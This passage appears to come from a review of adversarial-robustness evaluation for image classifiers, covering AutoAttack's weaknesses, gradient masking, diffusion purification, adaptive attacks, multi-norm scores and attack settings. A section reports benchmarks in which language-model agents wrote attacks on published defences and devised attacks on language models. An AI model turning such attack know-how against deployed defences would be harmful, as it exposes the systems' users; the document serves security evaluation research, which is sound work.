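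SODEF's transfer test, which used images made by attacking the original classifier, was much weaker than it looked. AutoAttack returns the image unchanged if it finds no adversarial example or if the model already misclassifies the image. The original classifier withstood AutoAttack on about 54% of the images, so most of the "adversarial" images given to SODEF were ordinary test images. AutoAttack also stops once the classifier gives a wrong answer, without trying to increase its confidence in that answer. The original classifier may therefore have only narrowly misclassified many of the altered images, which would make them easy for SODEF to classify correctly.

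Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on every image for 100 steps with each of three losses, and tested SODEF on all the resulting images. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% under the transferred AutoAttack images and 52.2% under the transferred APGD images. With an l_2 limit of 0.5, the corresponding accuracies were 66.8% and 58.2%. In both cases, the APGD results showed SODEF to be slightly less robust than the classifier it was meant to improve.

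Other defences in the table needed different attacks. The strongest test of Alfarra's defence was RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. For several others, the evaluators combined APGD with BPDA. BPDA usually treats the defence as if it left the image unchanged, an approximation that becomes less accurate when a defence alters the image many times.

Long computing times make weak evaluations more likely. Shi's defence takes 518 times as long to run as the model inside it, so AutoAttack's maximum of about 9,700 passes per image takes as long as about five million passes through that model alone. An evaluator with limited hardware may therefore use fewer steps or restarts on the models that need a more thorough search.

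### Diffusion models that clean the image

Diffusion purification is a popular test-time defence that has proved especially hard to evaluate. It adds random noise to the input, which is meant to drown out the attacker's changes. A diffusion model, trained to denoise images, then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's original evaluation used AutoAttack with estimated gradients and found 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later work found several reasons to distrust that figure.

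One is that an exact gradient depends on the intermediate results of every cleaning step, and storing them all can exceed a graphics card's memory. Early evaluations therefore used approximations. *ADBM* (2024) instead computes the full gradient with checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed. It also uses more attack steps and averages the gradient over many random runs. The paper concludes that previous adaptive tests of DiffPure were insufficient.

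BPDA's usual shortcut, which treats the defense as if it returned the image unchanged, doesn't solve the memory problem. It works well for a blur filter or JPEG compression because the output stays close to the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. An attack that uses the shortcut on them therefore follows the wrong gradient.

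Randomness in a defence can also keep the attack from finding adversarial examples. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knew the random numbers that the defence would use. It found that the defence depends largely on the attacker not knowing these numbers, and that the purifier does little to remove the adversarial change. Most threat models don't give the attacker this knowledge, so the result explains the defence's apparent robustness but should not replace its robust accuracy. *AutoAttackFix*, a code page by the same group (Liu, Liu and colleagues), describes a related fault in AutoAttack. AutoAttack uses a single output from a random model to decide whether an image fools it, so it may stop attacking an image that the model would classify correctly on the next try.

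Kassis and colleagues examined these problems together in 2025. According to Talluri's summary of their work in *AUTO-ART* (2026), earlier evaluations had computed gradients incorrectly and purified each image only once. The apparent robustness collapsed when both faults were corrected, even if the defence purified several copies of each image and took a majority vote.

*TARO* (2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues' DiffBreak attack reduced a DiffPure variant's robust accuracy to 0.0%. The attack makes smooth changes across broad areas of the image, which are hard for a denoiser to remove, and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep them inconspicuous. But it has no l_p limit. The fall from 70.64% to zero therefore reflects both a better attack and a different threat model, and doesn't measure DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255.

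Yoon's defence in the earlier table gives a fairer before-and-after comparison. It also cleans images with a generative model over many steps, and its accuracy at the same 8/255 limit fell from 69.71% to a corrected 33.7%. That is still well above the 0.0% of the classifier without purification, so a purifier can provide some robustness even when AutoAttack greatly overstates how much.

*TARO* proposes a new purifier and finds it substantially more robust to DiffBreak than older purifiers. But DiffBreak predates this purifier, so the result again shows only robustness to an existing attack. A stronger test would target the optimisation that TARO adds.

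### Masking in ordinary adversarial training

A model can satisfy all three RobustBench conditions and still have misleading gradients. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. Its training loss has one term for mistakes on unchanged images and another for how much a permitted change can alter the model's predictions. A number called beta sets the weight of the second term. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of beta, batch size and learning rate. (They are not the group that developed transformation-specific smoothing.)

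Li and colleagues' diagnosis used a first-order stationarity measure. For an l_infinity attack that ends at $x'$, it is

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x')\|_1 - \nabla L(x') \cdot (x' - x),$$

where $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The measure is the extra loss that the gradient predicts the attack could still gain within the limit. Suppose only one pixel value matters, its slope is 3 and the limit is 8. If the attack has raised that value by 8, the measure is 24 − 24 = 0. If it has raised it by only 2, the measure is 24 − 6 = 18, so the attack stopped early or the slope changed along the way. A low value is not proof of a good attack, because the measure is also zero when the gradient vanishes.

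Li and colleagues also proposed adding Gaussian noise during training to reduce the masking. Their finding means that a model's training method is not enough reason to leave out Square or skip the checks for gradient masking, though not every TRADES model necessarily has an inflated score.

Losses built from a difference between logits, such as DLR and the Carlini-Wagner loss, can also weaken an attack when one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's. The larger gradient dominates the search direction, even if a different direction would change the prediction sooner. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues, which separates the two terms, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

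### Designing an attack for one defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to avoid such faults. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included one, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke or substantially weakened all 13 defences they selected from recent machine learning conferences. Most of the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but often reused one that had worked against an earlier defence.

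They first read the paper and the source code and form hypotheses about why the original attack might have failed. They test these with simple experiments, such as taking more steps or plotting the loss near an image. Then they choose a loss and a search method, run the attack, and use its failures to improve both. They keep the attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

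The table shows the themes that recurred and how many of the 13 cases illustrate each. Most cases illustrate more than one.

| What the evaluator should do | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attack the complete defence, or a very similar function with usable gradients. | 7 |
| Find the components that matter most and target those. | 6 |
| Choose a goal that makes the search easier, such as imitating an image from another class. | 6 |
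| Check that a higher loss really means a more successful attack. | 5 |
| Try different search methods, including black-box ones, with enough steps and repetitions. | 5 |
| If the defence includes adversarial training, use a strong adaptive attack during that training. | 3 |

AutoAttack helps mainly with the choice of search method. It cannot tell which component matters, or whether its loss is suited to the defence.

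A defence by Roth and colleagues shows why the loss matters. It tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise $\delta$ to the image and seeing how the logits change. If the classifier predicts class $y$, the detector computes, for each other class $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right] + \left(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\right),$$

and rejects the image if the result is too high. Suppose that the threshold is 2 and that an ordinary image has a lead of 5 for its predicted class, which noise reduces to 4. The result is −4 + 5 = 1, and the image passes. PGD pushes the classifier towards great confidence in the wrong class. If that class leads by 20 and noise reduces the lead to 8, the result is −8 + 20 = 12. An attack that looks for the smallest change has the opposite problem. Its image may lead by only 0.1, but noise pushes it back across the boundary and puts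 another class ahead by 3, which gives 3.1. The detector rejects both.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore stopped trying to maximise the classifier's error. They picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for a permitted change that would give the attacked image nearly the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the ordinary image. The result looks normal to the detector because its confidence is normal. The original paper had claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When the attack also averaged its objective over random noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images. The original evaluation had averaged over noise too, but with the standard PGD loss, which still produced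 overconfident images.

### Skill and comparability

A serious disadvantage of adaptive attacks is that their results depend on who designs them. Suppose an experienced group spends a month attacking one defence and reduces its accuracy to 40%, while the designers of another spend a day attacking their own and reduce its accuracy to 60%. These figures don't show which defence is more robust. People who design a defence also have little incentive to break it. AutoAttack gives every model the same test, which is why RobustBench uses it for its rankings. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on outside researchers to submit attacks, but too few did, according to the *RobustBench* paper.

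The objection applies much more to failed attacks than to successful ones, because anyone can check an adversarial example, however much skill it took to find. Tramèr and colleagues shared their results with the designers of all 13 defences, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. A failed adaptive attack is informative only if the evaluator describes what they tried and why it should have worked.

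AutoAttack is suitable for ranking similar models that meet its conditions. A claim that a new mechanism provides robustness also needs to be tested with an attack on that mechanism, preferably by someone who did not design it.

### A 2026 defence that relies on AutoAttack

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents a CIFAR-10 network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit stores a direction on a circle, initially random, and neighbouring units pull one another towards alignment over several steps. The method, called OPL, trains the network first to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify. It never trains on adversarial examples.

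OPL's main result is 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255 under the rand version of AutoAttack. That would be high even for an adversarially trained model, and the paper's other tests give reasons to doubt it.

| Test of OPL at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, rand version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 76.10% |
| Examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

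The transfer attack had no access to OPL's gradients, yet it left accuracy 6 points lower than AutoAttack did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues cite Square's weaker result as evidence that OPL's gradients are useful, but earlier tests showed that Square often does badly on random models. They acknowledge that accuracy is lower under the transfer attack and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further.

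OPL's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%. This removes its claimed lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure, whose own score of 71.29% in the comparison is doubtful for the reasons given above. OPL's accuracy could be lower still if an image counted only when OPL classified it correctly under both attacks. AutoAttack fooled OPL on about 10% of the test images, and the transfer attack fooled it on about 16%. If these were all different images, the combined accuracy would be about 60%.

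The choice of settings adds to the doubt. Habibi and colleagues test ten configurations with the same version of AutoAttack. Their main model has the highest score, while six configurations with four-dimensional oscillators score between 0.02% and 4.01%. The difference might come from a real effect of the oscillators, or from gradients that become misleading only in two dimensions. A search for the highest AutoAttack score would favour both.

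An adaptive attack could distinguish between these explanations. One option is to fix the starting directions and run the full standard AutoAttack, including Square with many restarts, on the resulting deterministic network. Another is to start APGD from the successful transferred images and average over more random starts until the result stops changing. The four-dimensional networks could also serve as surrogates in a transfer attack. They have almost the same design as OPL and almost no robustness, so their gradients lead to adversarial examples, which may fool OPL more often than examples from an unrelated ResNet.

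### AI agents as attackers

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, every defence could face an attacker of the same skill with the same budget. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how close language models had come to this. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program to produce adversarial examples within a fixed limit. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to below half the clean accuracy.

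The agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published defences and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the simplified defences (18) but fewer of the published ones (6). Success on the simplified defences was therefore a poor predictor of success on published research code.

The agents worked through four stages, which show where the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent failed on the 51 published defences.

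| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step gradient attack work | 13 |
| Extend it to an effective iterative attack | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary programming problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that it didn't contain. The agents also struggled with problems that required insight, and never found the correct remedy when a defence's gradients looked usable but did not guide the attack to a solution. Giving them the paper that described the defence did not help, and sometimes made the results worse.

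These results come from models of early 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents devised language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes this kind of automated search as a minimum test for defences. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The newer result weakens that claim, but its attacks search over text, so it doesn't show that agents can now repair the misleading gradients that stopped them on image classifiers.

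## What does a score for one kind and size of change leave out?

Even a perfect attack measures robustness only to the changes that its threat model permits. AutoAttack with an l_infinity limit of 8/255 never rotates an image, and its score doesn't show how accuracy would change at a limit of 4/255 or 12/255.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another. They adversarially trained networks against l_infinity changes, then attacked them with the same grid of rotations and shifts they used on standard networks.

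| Network | Clean | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity-trained | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, l_infinity-trained | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |

On CIFAR-10, training against pixel changes hardly helped, although it gave somewhat more protection against small warps in Jordan and colleagues' tests. On MNIST, it made the network much easier to fool, and shifts caused the difference. Moving a digit by up to 3 pixels reduced the trained network's accuracy to 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the standard network. Rotations alone affected the two networks about equally. Each row describes only one network, so chance could explain gaps of a few points, but almost certainly not the 56-point gap under shifts.

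Engstrom and colleagues also applied both kinds of change to the same image, running PGD at several l_infinity limits, first alone and then together with random or grid-searched rotations and shifts. The losses in accuracy roughly added up. If pixel changes alone lowered a model's accuracy by 30 points and rotations and shifts alone lowered it by 40, the combined attack would lower it by about 70. This doesn't show that one change makes the other more effective, because two separate attacks that succeeded on entirely different images would give the same total if the evaluator counted an image as broken whenever either attack succeeded.

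### Worst case and average

An evaluator who tests several kinds of change can summarise the results in different ways. Let $r_i^{(k)}$ be 1 if the classifier gets image $i$ right under every permitted change of kind $k$, and 0 otherwise. With $K$ kinds and $n$ images, the worst-case accuracy and the average accuracy are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k r_i^{(k)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{(k)}.$$

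Some papers instead use "worst case" for the lowest of the $K$ separate accuracies, which can be higher than the worst-case accuracy defined here. If a model has 70% accuracy under shifts, 60% under pixel changes and 50% under warps, the average is 60% and the lowest score is 50%. The worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how often the three attacks fool the model on the same images.

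Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack in three norms on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per model. The table shows five of their models, with averages calculated from their results.

| Model | Trained against | l_1, limit 12 | l_2, limit 0.5 | l_infinity, limit 8/255 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | l_infinity | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 49.7% | 10.3% |
| Gowal | l_infinity | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% | 46.6% | 9.1% |
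| Rade | l_2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Jiang | l_1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Maini | all three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 45.2% | 35.5% |

The models by Gowal and Maini have nearly the same average score, but their lowest scores differ by 26 points. Someone who looked only at the l_infinity column would choose Cui's model, but l_1 changes fool that model on almost 90% of images. The l_1 limit allows very large changes to a few values, and training that caps the change to each value at 8 steps never includes images changed that way.

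Rade's model beat Maini's in every column, even though Maini's was trained against all three norms. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training norm.

### A 23.5-point gap

In the abstract of *AUTO-ART*, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. In the results section, however, 23.5 points is the mean drop from a model's l_infinity score to its lowest score in any norm. The drop from the l_infinity score to the average is 12.3 points, so the gap between the average and the lowest score is 11.2 points, about half the figure in the abstract.

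The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. Talluri lists five l_infinity limits from 0.01 to 0.3 and four l_1 limits from 1 to 10, but does not state which of them the figure uses. Only one attack covers the l_1 norm. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack at its usual limits, and their results suggest a much larger drop. Eleven of their CIFAR-10 models were trained for l_infinity robustness and kept some accuracy at 8/255. On average, these models scored 50.5 points lower in the l_1 test than in the l_infinity test. Talluri's general finding, that an l_infinity score can hide a serious weakness in another norm, is well supported, but the 23.5-point drop is not a reliable measure of that weakness.

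Talluri also summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. Worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where the averages had improved. Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as attacks and strengths are added, so it means little without a list of those tested. An average also depends on that list, and adding an easy attack raises it.

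### From one size to a curve

A curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size shows what a single limit leaves out. Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get image $i$ wrong, or 0 if it is already wrong. The robust accuracy at size $\epsilon$ is the share of images for which $d_i$ is larger than $\epsilon$:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_i > \epsilon].$$

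The curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. Suppose the smallest changes that cause an error on four images are 6, 9, 9 and 10 colour steps for model A, and 2, 4, 15 and 20 for model B.

| Limit, in colour steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 75% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 50% |

Model A is more robust than model B at the usual perturbation limit of 8, but less robust at 12. A leaderboard that tests only one size can't show this reversal.

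*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that Dong and colleagues had already used such curves to evaluate defences. AutoAttack needs a separate run for every point on the curve, whereas a minimum-norm attack such as FAB estimates each $d_i$ directly and so gives the whole curve at once. Such an attack may find larger changes than necessary, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true curve at every size.

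Scionis and colleagues also turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient and uses that distance as its first limit on the size of the change. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it shrinks the limit towards the size of the smallest successful change so far, and otherwise it expands the limit. The step size grows and shrinks with the limit.

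### Ensembles for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues combined this attack with several existing minimum-norm attacks. They chose the ensembles using 17 of 30 models (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet) and tested them on the other 13. Like AutoAE, their method repeatedly picks the addition that gives the largest gain per pass, but it measures the gain over the whole curve instead of at one size.

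The ensembles have limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue the same run if the result is unclear. In the largest l_infinity ensemble, the new form of APGD uses 7,500 of the 12,000 passes.

To compare attacks, they measured the area under each curve. This area equals the average of the $d_i$, so a stronger attack has a smaller area. If $A$ is the area for the attack being scored, $A^*$ the area when every attack in the pool runs at its full budget, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ the size at which the full pool fools the model on every image, the score is

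$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A^*}.$$

An attack that matches the full pool scores 100%. The table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models.

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at its usual size | Mean accuracy left at that size, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
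| l_2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l_infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

For l_infinity changes at the usual leaderboard size, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger, and it never averaged more than 6,691 passes per image on these models. Scionis and colleagues point out that this comparison favours AutoAttack, because they chose their ensembles for the whole curve. That choice also gives their ensembles an advantage in the whole-curve comparison.

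The count of wins also depends on how AutoAttack's curve was drawn. The curve comes from running AutoAttack at ten sizes per model and joining the results with straight lines. Suppose accuracy is 50% at a size of 4 and 40% at 6. The line gives 45% at 5, but if AutoAttack would have left 43%, the line makes it look weaker than it is. Where the true curve is above the line, AutoAttack looks stronger than it is. Five of the ten l_infinity wins are by less than 0.3 points on the area score, so small errors of this kind could change the count.

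The reference curve comes from Scionis and colleagues' own pool of attacks, which does not include AutoAttack. On any one model, both methods have the same reference, so the smaller area counts as the win whatever $A^*$ is. But the reference does affect how close an attack appears to be to the true worst case. A score of 99% means that the attack is almost as strong as the whole pool, and the pool may be weak. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, so they could all fail on a model with masked gradients, and the ensemble would still score nearly 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such models faithfully.

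### How far rankings move

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at each of the ten sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under l_2 changes, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under l_infinity changes. Some of this movement is expected, because near a size of zero the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy, and at very large sizes a few images that a model still classifies correctly can decide its place. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models change order beyond the usual l_infinity size.

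They propose ranking models by the area under the curve instead. Their Defense Optimality Index divides a model's area by that of a hypothetical best model, which has the largest $d_i$ of any tested model on each image. The divisor is the same for every model, so the index ranks models by their average $d_i$.

An index that covers a range of sizes can reverse the order of two models at the usual size. With an l_2 limit of 0.5, Cui's model has 70.9% robust accuracy and Maini's has 58.9%. But Maini's model has the higher index, 60.4% compared with 58.3%, so it must do better at some other sizes.

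The index doesn't depend on a single size of change, but it gives every size equal weight. In the four-image example, model B has a higher average than model A (10.25 steps compared with 8.5) because it resists very large changes to two images. For a user who cares about changes of up to 8 steps, model A is still the better choice. Scionis and colleagues likewise advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

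Comparing the curves can also save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model, because further passes on it can only widen the gap. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

### Is CIFAR-10 at 8/255 a useful test?

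RobustBench's best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with an l_infinity limit of 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that this setting is a poor guide to practical robustness, because the changes made to the images are unrealistically easy to detect and results on such small images do not generalise to larger ones.

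They attacked normally trained networks, then trained a simple detector to tell attacked images from unchanged ones. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into patterns of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a detector that is given only the image.

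| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Fooled it and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, l_2 | 100% | 42.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |

PGD was as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so the problem is not specific to AutoAttack. Both attacks can use the whole permitted change, while Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which makes their changes harder to detect. The 2024 revision of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that people can also detect AutoAttack's changes.

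Attacks were easier to detect at higher resolutions. On photographs of faces, the detector missed 21.7% of AutoAttack's images at a width of 32 pixels and none at 128. On ImageNet, the share it missed fell from 11% to 0.7%, but if half the test images were unchanged, the detector's other scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about a third of the unchanged images. A second detector, which uses the network's internal responses, wrongly flagged only about 3% of the unchanged 128-pixel ImageNet images and still caught nearly every attack.

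All the networks in these experiments were undefended, although RobustBench exists to rank defended ones. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, either. An attacker who knows about a detector can often choose changes that avoid it, as the breaking of Roth and colleagues' detector showed.

A detectable change still counts under RobustBench's threat model, which has no detector. The permitted set at 8/255 contains every smaller l_infinity change, so a model that is truly robust at 8/255 is also robust to fainter changes. A demanding limit therefore doesn't make a high score misleading, but it can hide differences between weaker models. Lorenz and colleagues worry that this holds back methods useful in practice, since a defence that helps only at 2/255 may look worthless at 8/255.

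In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, AutoAttack reduced nearly all of the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so the study used FGSM and PGD as its main tests. These weaker attacks spread the scores out, but they make it harder to tell a robust model from one on which the attack failed. Running AutoAttack with a smaller limit on the size of the change would avoid that.

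A fixed setting makes results comparable. If each paper chose its own dataset and limit, a higher score could come from a better defence or from an easier test. Croce and colleagues created RobustBench to show which ideas for training robust models are most promising, and a common test serves that purpose even if no real attacker would work under the same limit. *Beyond Accuracy* repeats Lorenz and colleagues' criticisms but still reports AutoAttack results because the attack remains an important benchmark.

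## How much do results depend on the attack's settings?

Even when the dataset, norm and epsilon are fixed, an attack's settings can change the measured robust accuracy by more than 20 points. Croce and Hein attacked Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 model using PGD with the DLR loss, 100 iterations and five restarts. The model's robust accuracy was 61.40% with a step size of epsilon/10 and 38.23% with a step size of 2 epsilon. Under the full AutoAttack, it was 29.35%. A poor setting weakens the search, so it always makes the model look more robust than it is.

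### Step size

The best step size varies by model. The table compares the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models, including one by Shafahi and colleagues, under plain PGD and under APGD with the same loss and budget.

| Model | PGD, epsilon/10 | PGD, epsilon/4 | PGD, 2 epsilon | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 53.13% | 53.04% | 54.41% | 52.65% |
| Shafahi | 45.46% | 46.43% | 50.03% | 44.56% |
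| Atzmon | 57.45% | 51.99% | 44.62% | 44.50% |
| Wang and Zhang | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% | 40.33% |

On Engstrom's model, all three step sizes give nearly the same robust accuracy. On the last two models, using a small step size would overstate it by at least 13 and 23 points, respectively.

Croce and Hein designed APGD to adjust its own step size so that the user doesn't have to choose one. They tested it on 43 models trained for l_infinity robustness against six versions of PGD, which used the three step sizes above, each with and without momentum. All the attacks had 100 iterations and five restarts.

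| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum and epsilon/4 | Average accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The counts are a demanding test of APGD because they compare it with the best of the six PGD versions on each model, which an evaluator could find only by running all six. The averages compare APGD with the single version that was most often the best, and the gap is only one or two points. A well-chosen fixed step is therefore adequate for most models, but the evaluator can't know in advance which models are the exceptions.

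The best step size also depends on epsilon. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-generated images, tested ten-step PGD attacks made on some detectors and transferred to others. It measured success as the relative fall in AUROC, a score for how well a detector separates real images from generated ones. At an epsilon of 8/255 (about 0.031), steps of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 gave success rates of 64.8%, 57.6% and 40.1%. At 16/255, the best step was 0.03, with a success rate of 78.7%. One likely reason is that ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.1, while crossing the permitted range at 16/255 takes 0.125. Using one fixed step size for a curve of accuracy against epsilon may therefore make the attack weaker at some points than at others.

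### Why a step of 2 epsilon sometimes wins

With a step size of 2 epsilon, each PGD step produces an image in which every pixel value with a non-zero gradient is at one end of its allowed range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and epsilon is 8, so it may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. A step of 16 from any point in that range reaches or passes one end, and the projection leaves the value at exactly 92 or 108. Five runs of 100 steps can test up to 500 such images, many of them far apart.

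Large steps are inefficient on a model with useful gradients, because the search keeps overshooting and can't settle near a peak. But when the gradients are masked, small steps are worse, because they follow a misleading slope around one small region, while large steps at least reach other regions. Croce and Hein describe PGD with this step size as an "informed random search" and think these defences probably make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent. Square Attack also tries only the two extreme values for each pixel, and it too does well on some of these models.

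APGD starts with the same step size, but its momentum dampens the jumps, and it halves the step when progress slows. This probably explains why it came second on Wang and Zhang's model. With the CW and DLR losses, PGD beat APGD by more than one point only on models where 2 epsilon was the best step size. When the largest step works best, an evaluator should therefore suspect gradient masking and try other kinds of attack. On all of these models, the full AutoAttack reduced accuracy more than any version of PGD did.

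### Iterations and restarts

An attack with too few iterations may be unable to reach an adversarial example. A pixel value that starts at one edge of its permitted range needs 20 steps of epsilon/10 to reach the other edge, so an attack with only ten steps of that size would be unable to reach part of the permitted set.

Beyond that minimum, adding iterations to PGD with a fixed step size often helps little. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four robust models, using seven step sizes from epsilon/100 to 2 epsilon. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value that APGD reached. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

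Some defences must be tested with very long attacks. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) mentions a defence whose accuracy after 1,000 attack iterations was about seven times its accuracy after one million. The paper doesn't name the defence, so the figure is hard to check, but the example shows why a fixed number of iterations can't suit every model.

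Restarts help when the result depends on where the search begins. Croce and Hein's tables include results for APGD using the cross-entropy loss after one run, as in AutoAttack, and after five runs.

| Model | 1 run | 5 runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 51.72% | 51.52% | 0.20 points |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 89.40% | 1.17 points |
| Jang, MNIST | 94.05% | 92.45% | 1.60 points |
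| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.38% | 7.61 points |

Restarts made the largest difference on the model with masked gradients, but five runs still left its accuracy about 12 points above the 20.44% reached by a single run of Square. Restarts therefore did not replace the need for a different kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise repeating any attack with a random starting point several times on each image. They also warn that close variants of PGD are unlikely to give very different results from PGD.

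Extra restarts can lower every model's robustness score without changing a paper's conclusion. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines a variant of attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate parts of an image to one another. Its original results averaged the success of several PGD runs. With three random starts per image, the attacks succeeded more often on all the models, but networks with differential attention were still generally more vulnerable than those with ordinary attention.

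### Loss and number of targets

The wrong loss can make a model look more robust than it is at every step size. On Atzmon's CIFAR-10 model, all the versions of PGD and APGD left exactly 78.94% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss. With the CW loss, the same attacks left between 40% and 42.3%. The DLR loss was less reliable than CW when the steps were small, leaving 57.45% at epsilon/10 compared with 40.37% for CW. An evaluator who tests several losses at only one step size could therefore pick the wrong one.

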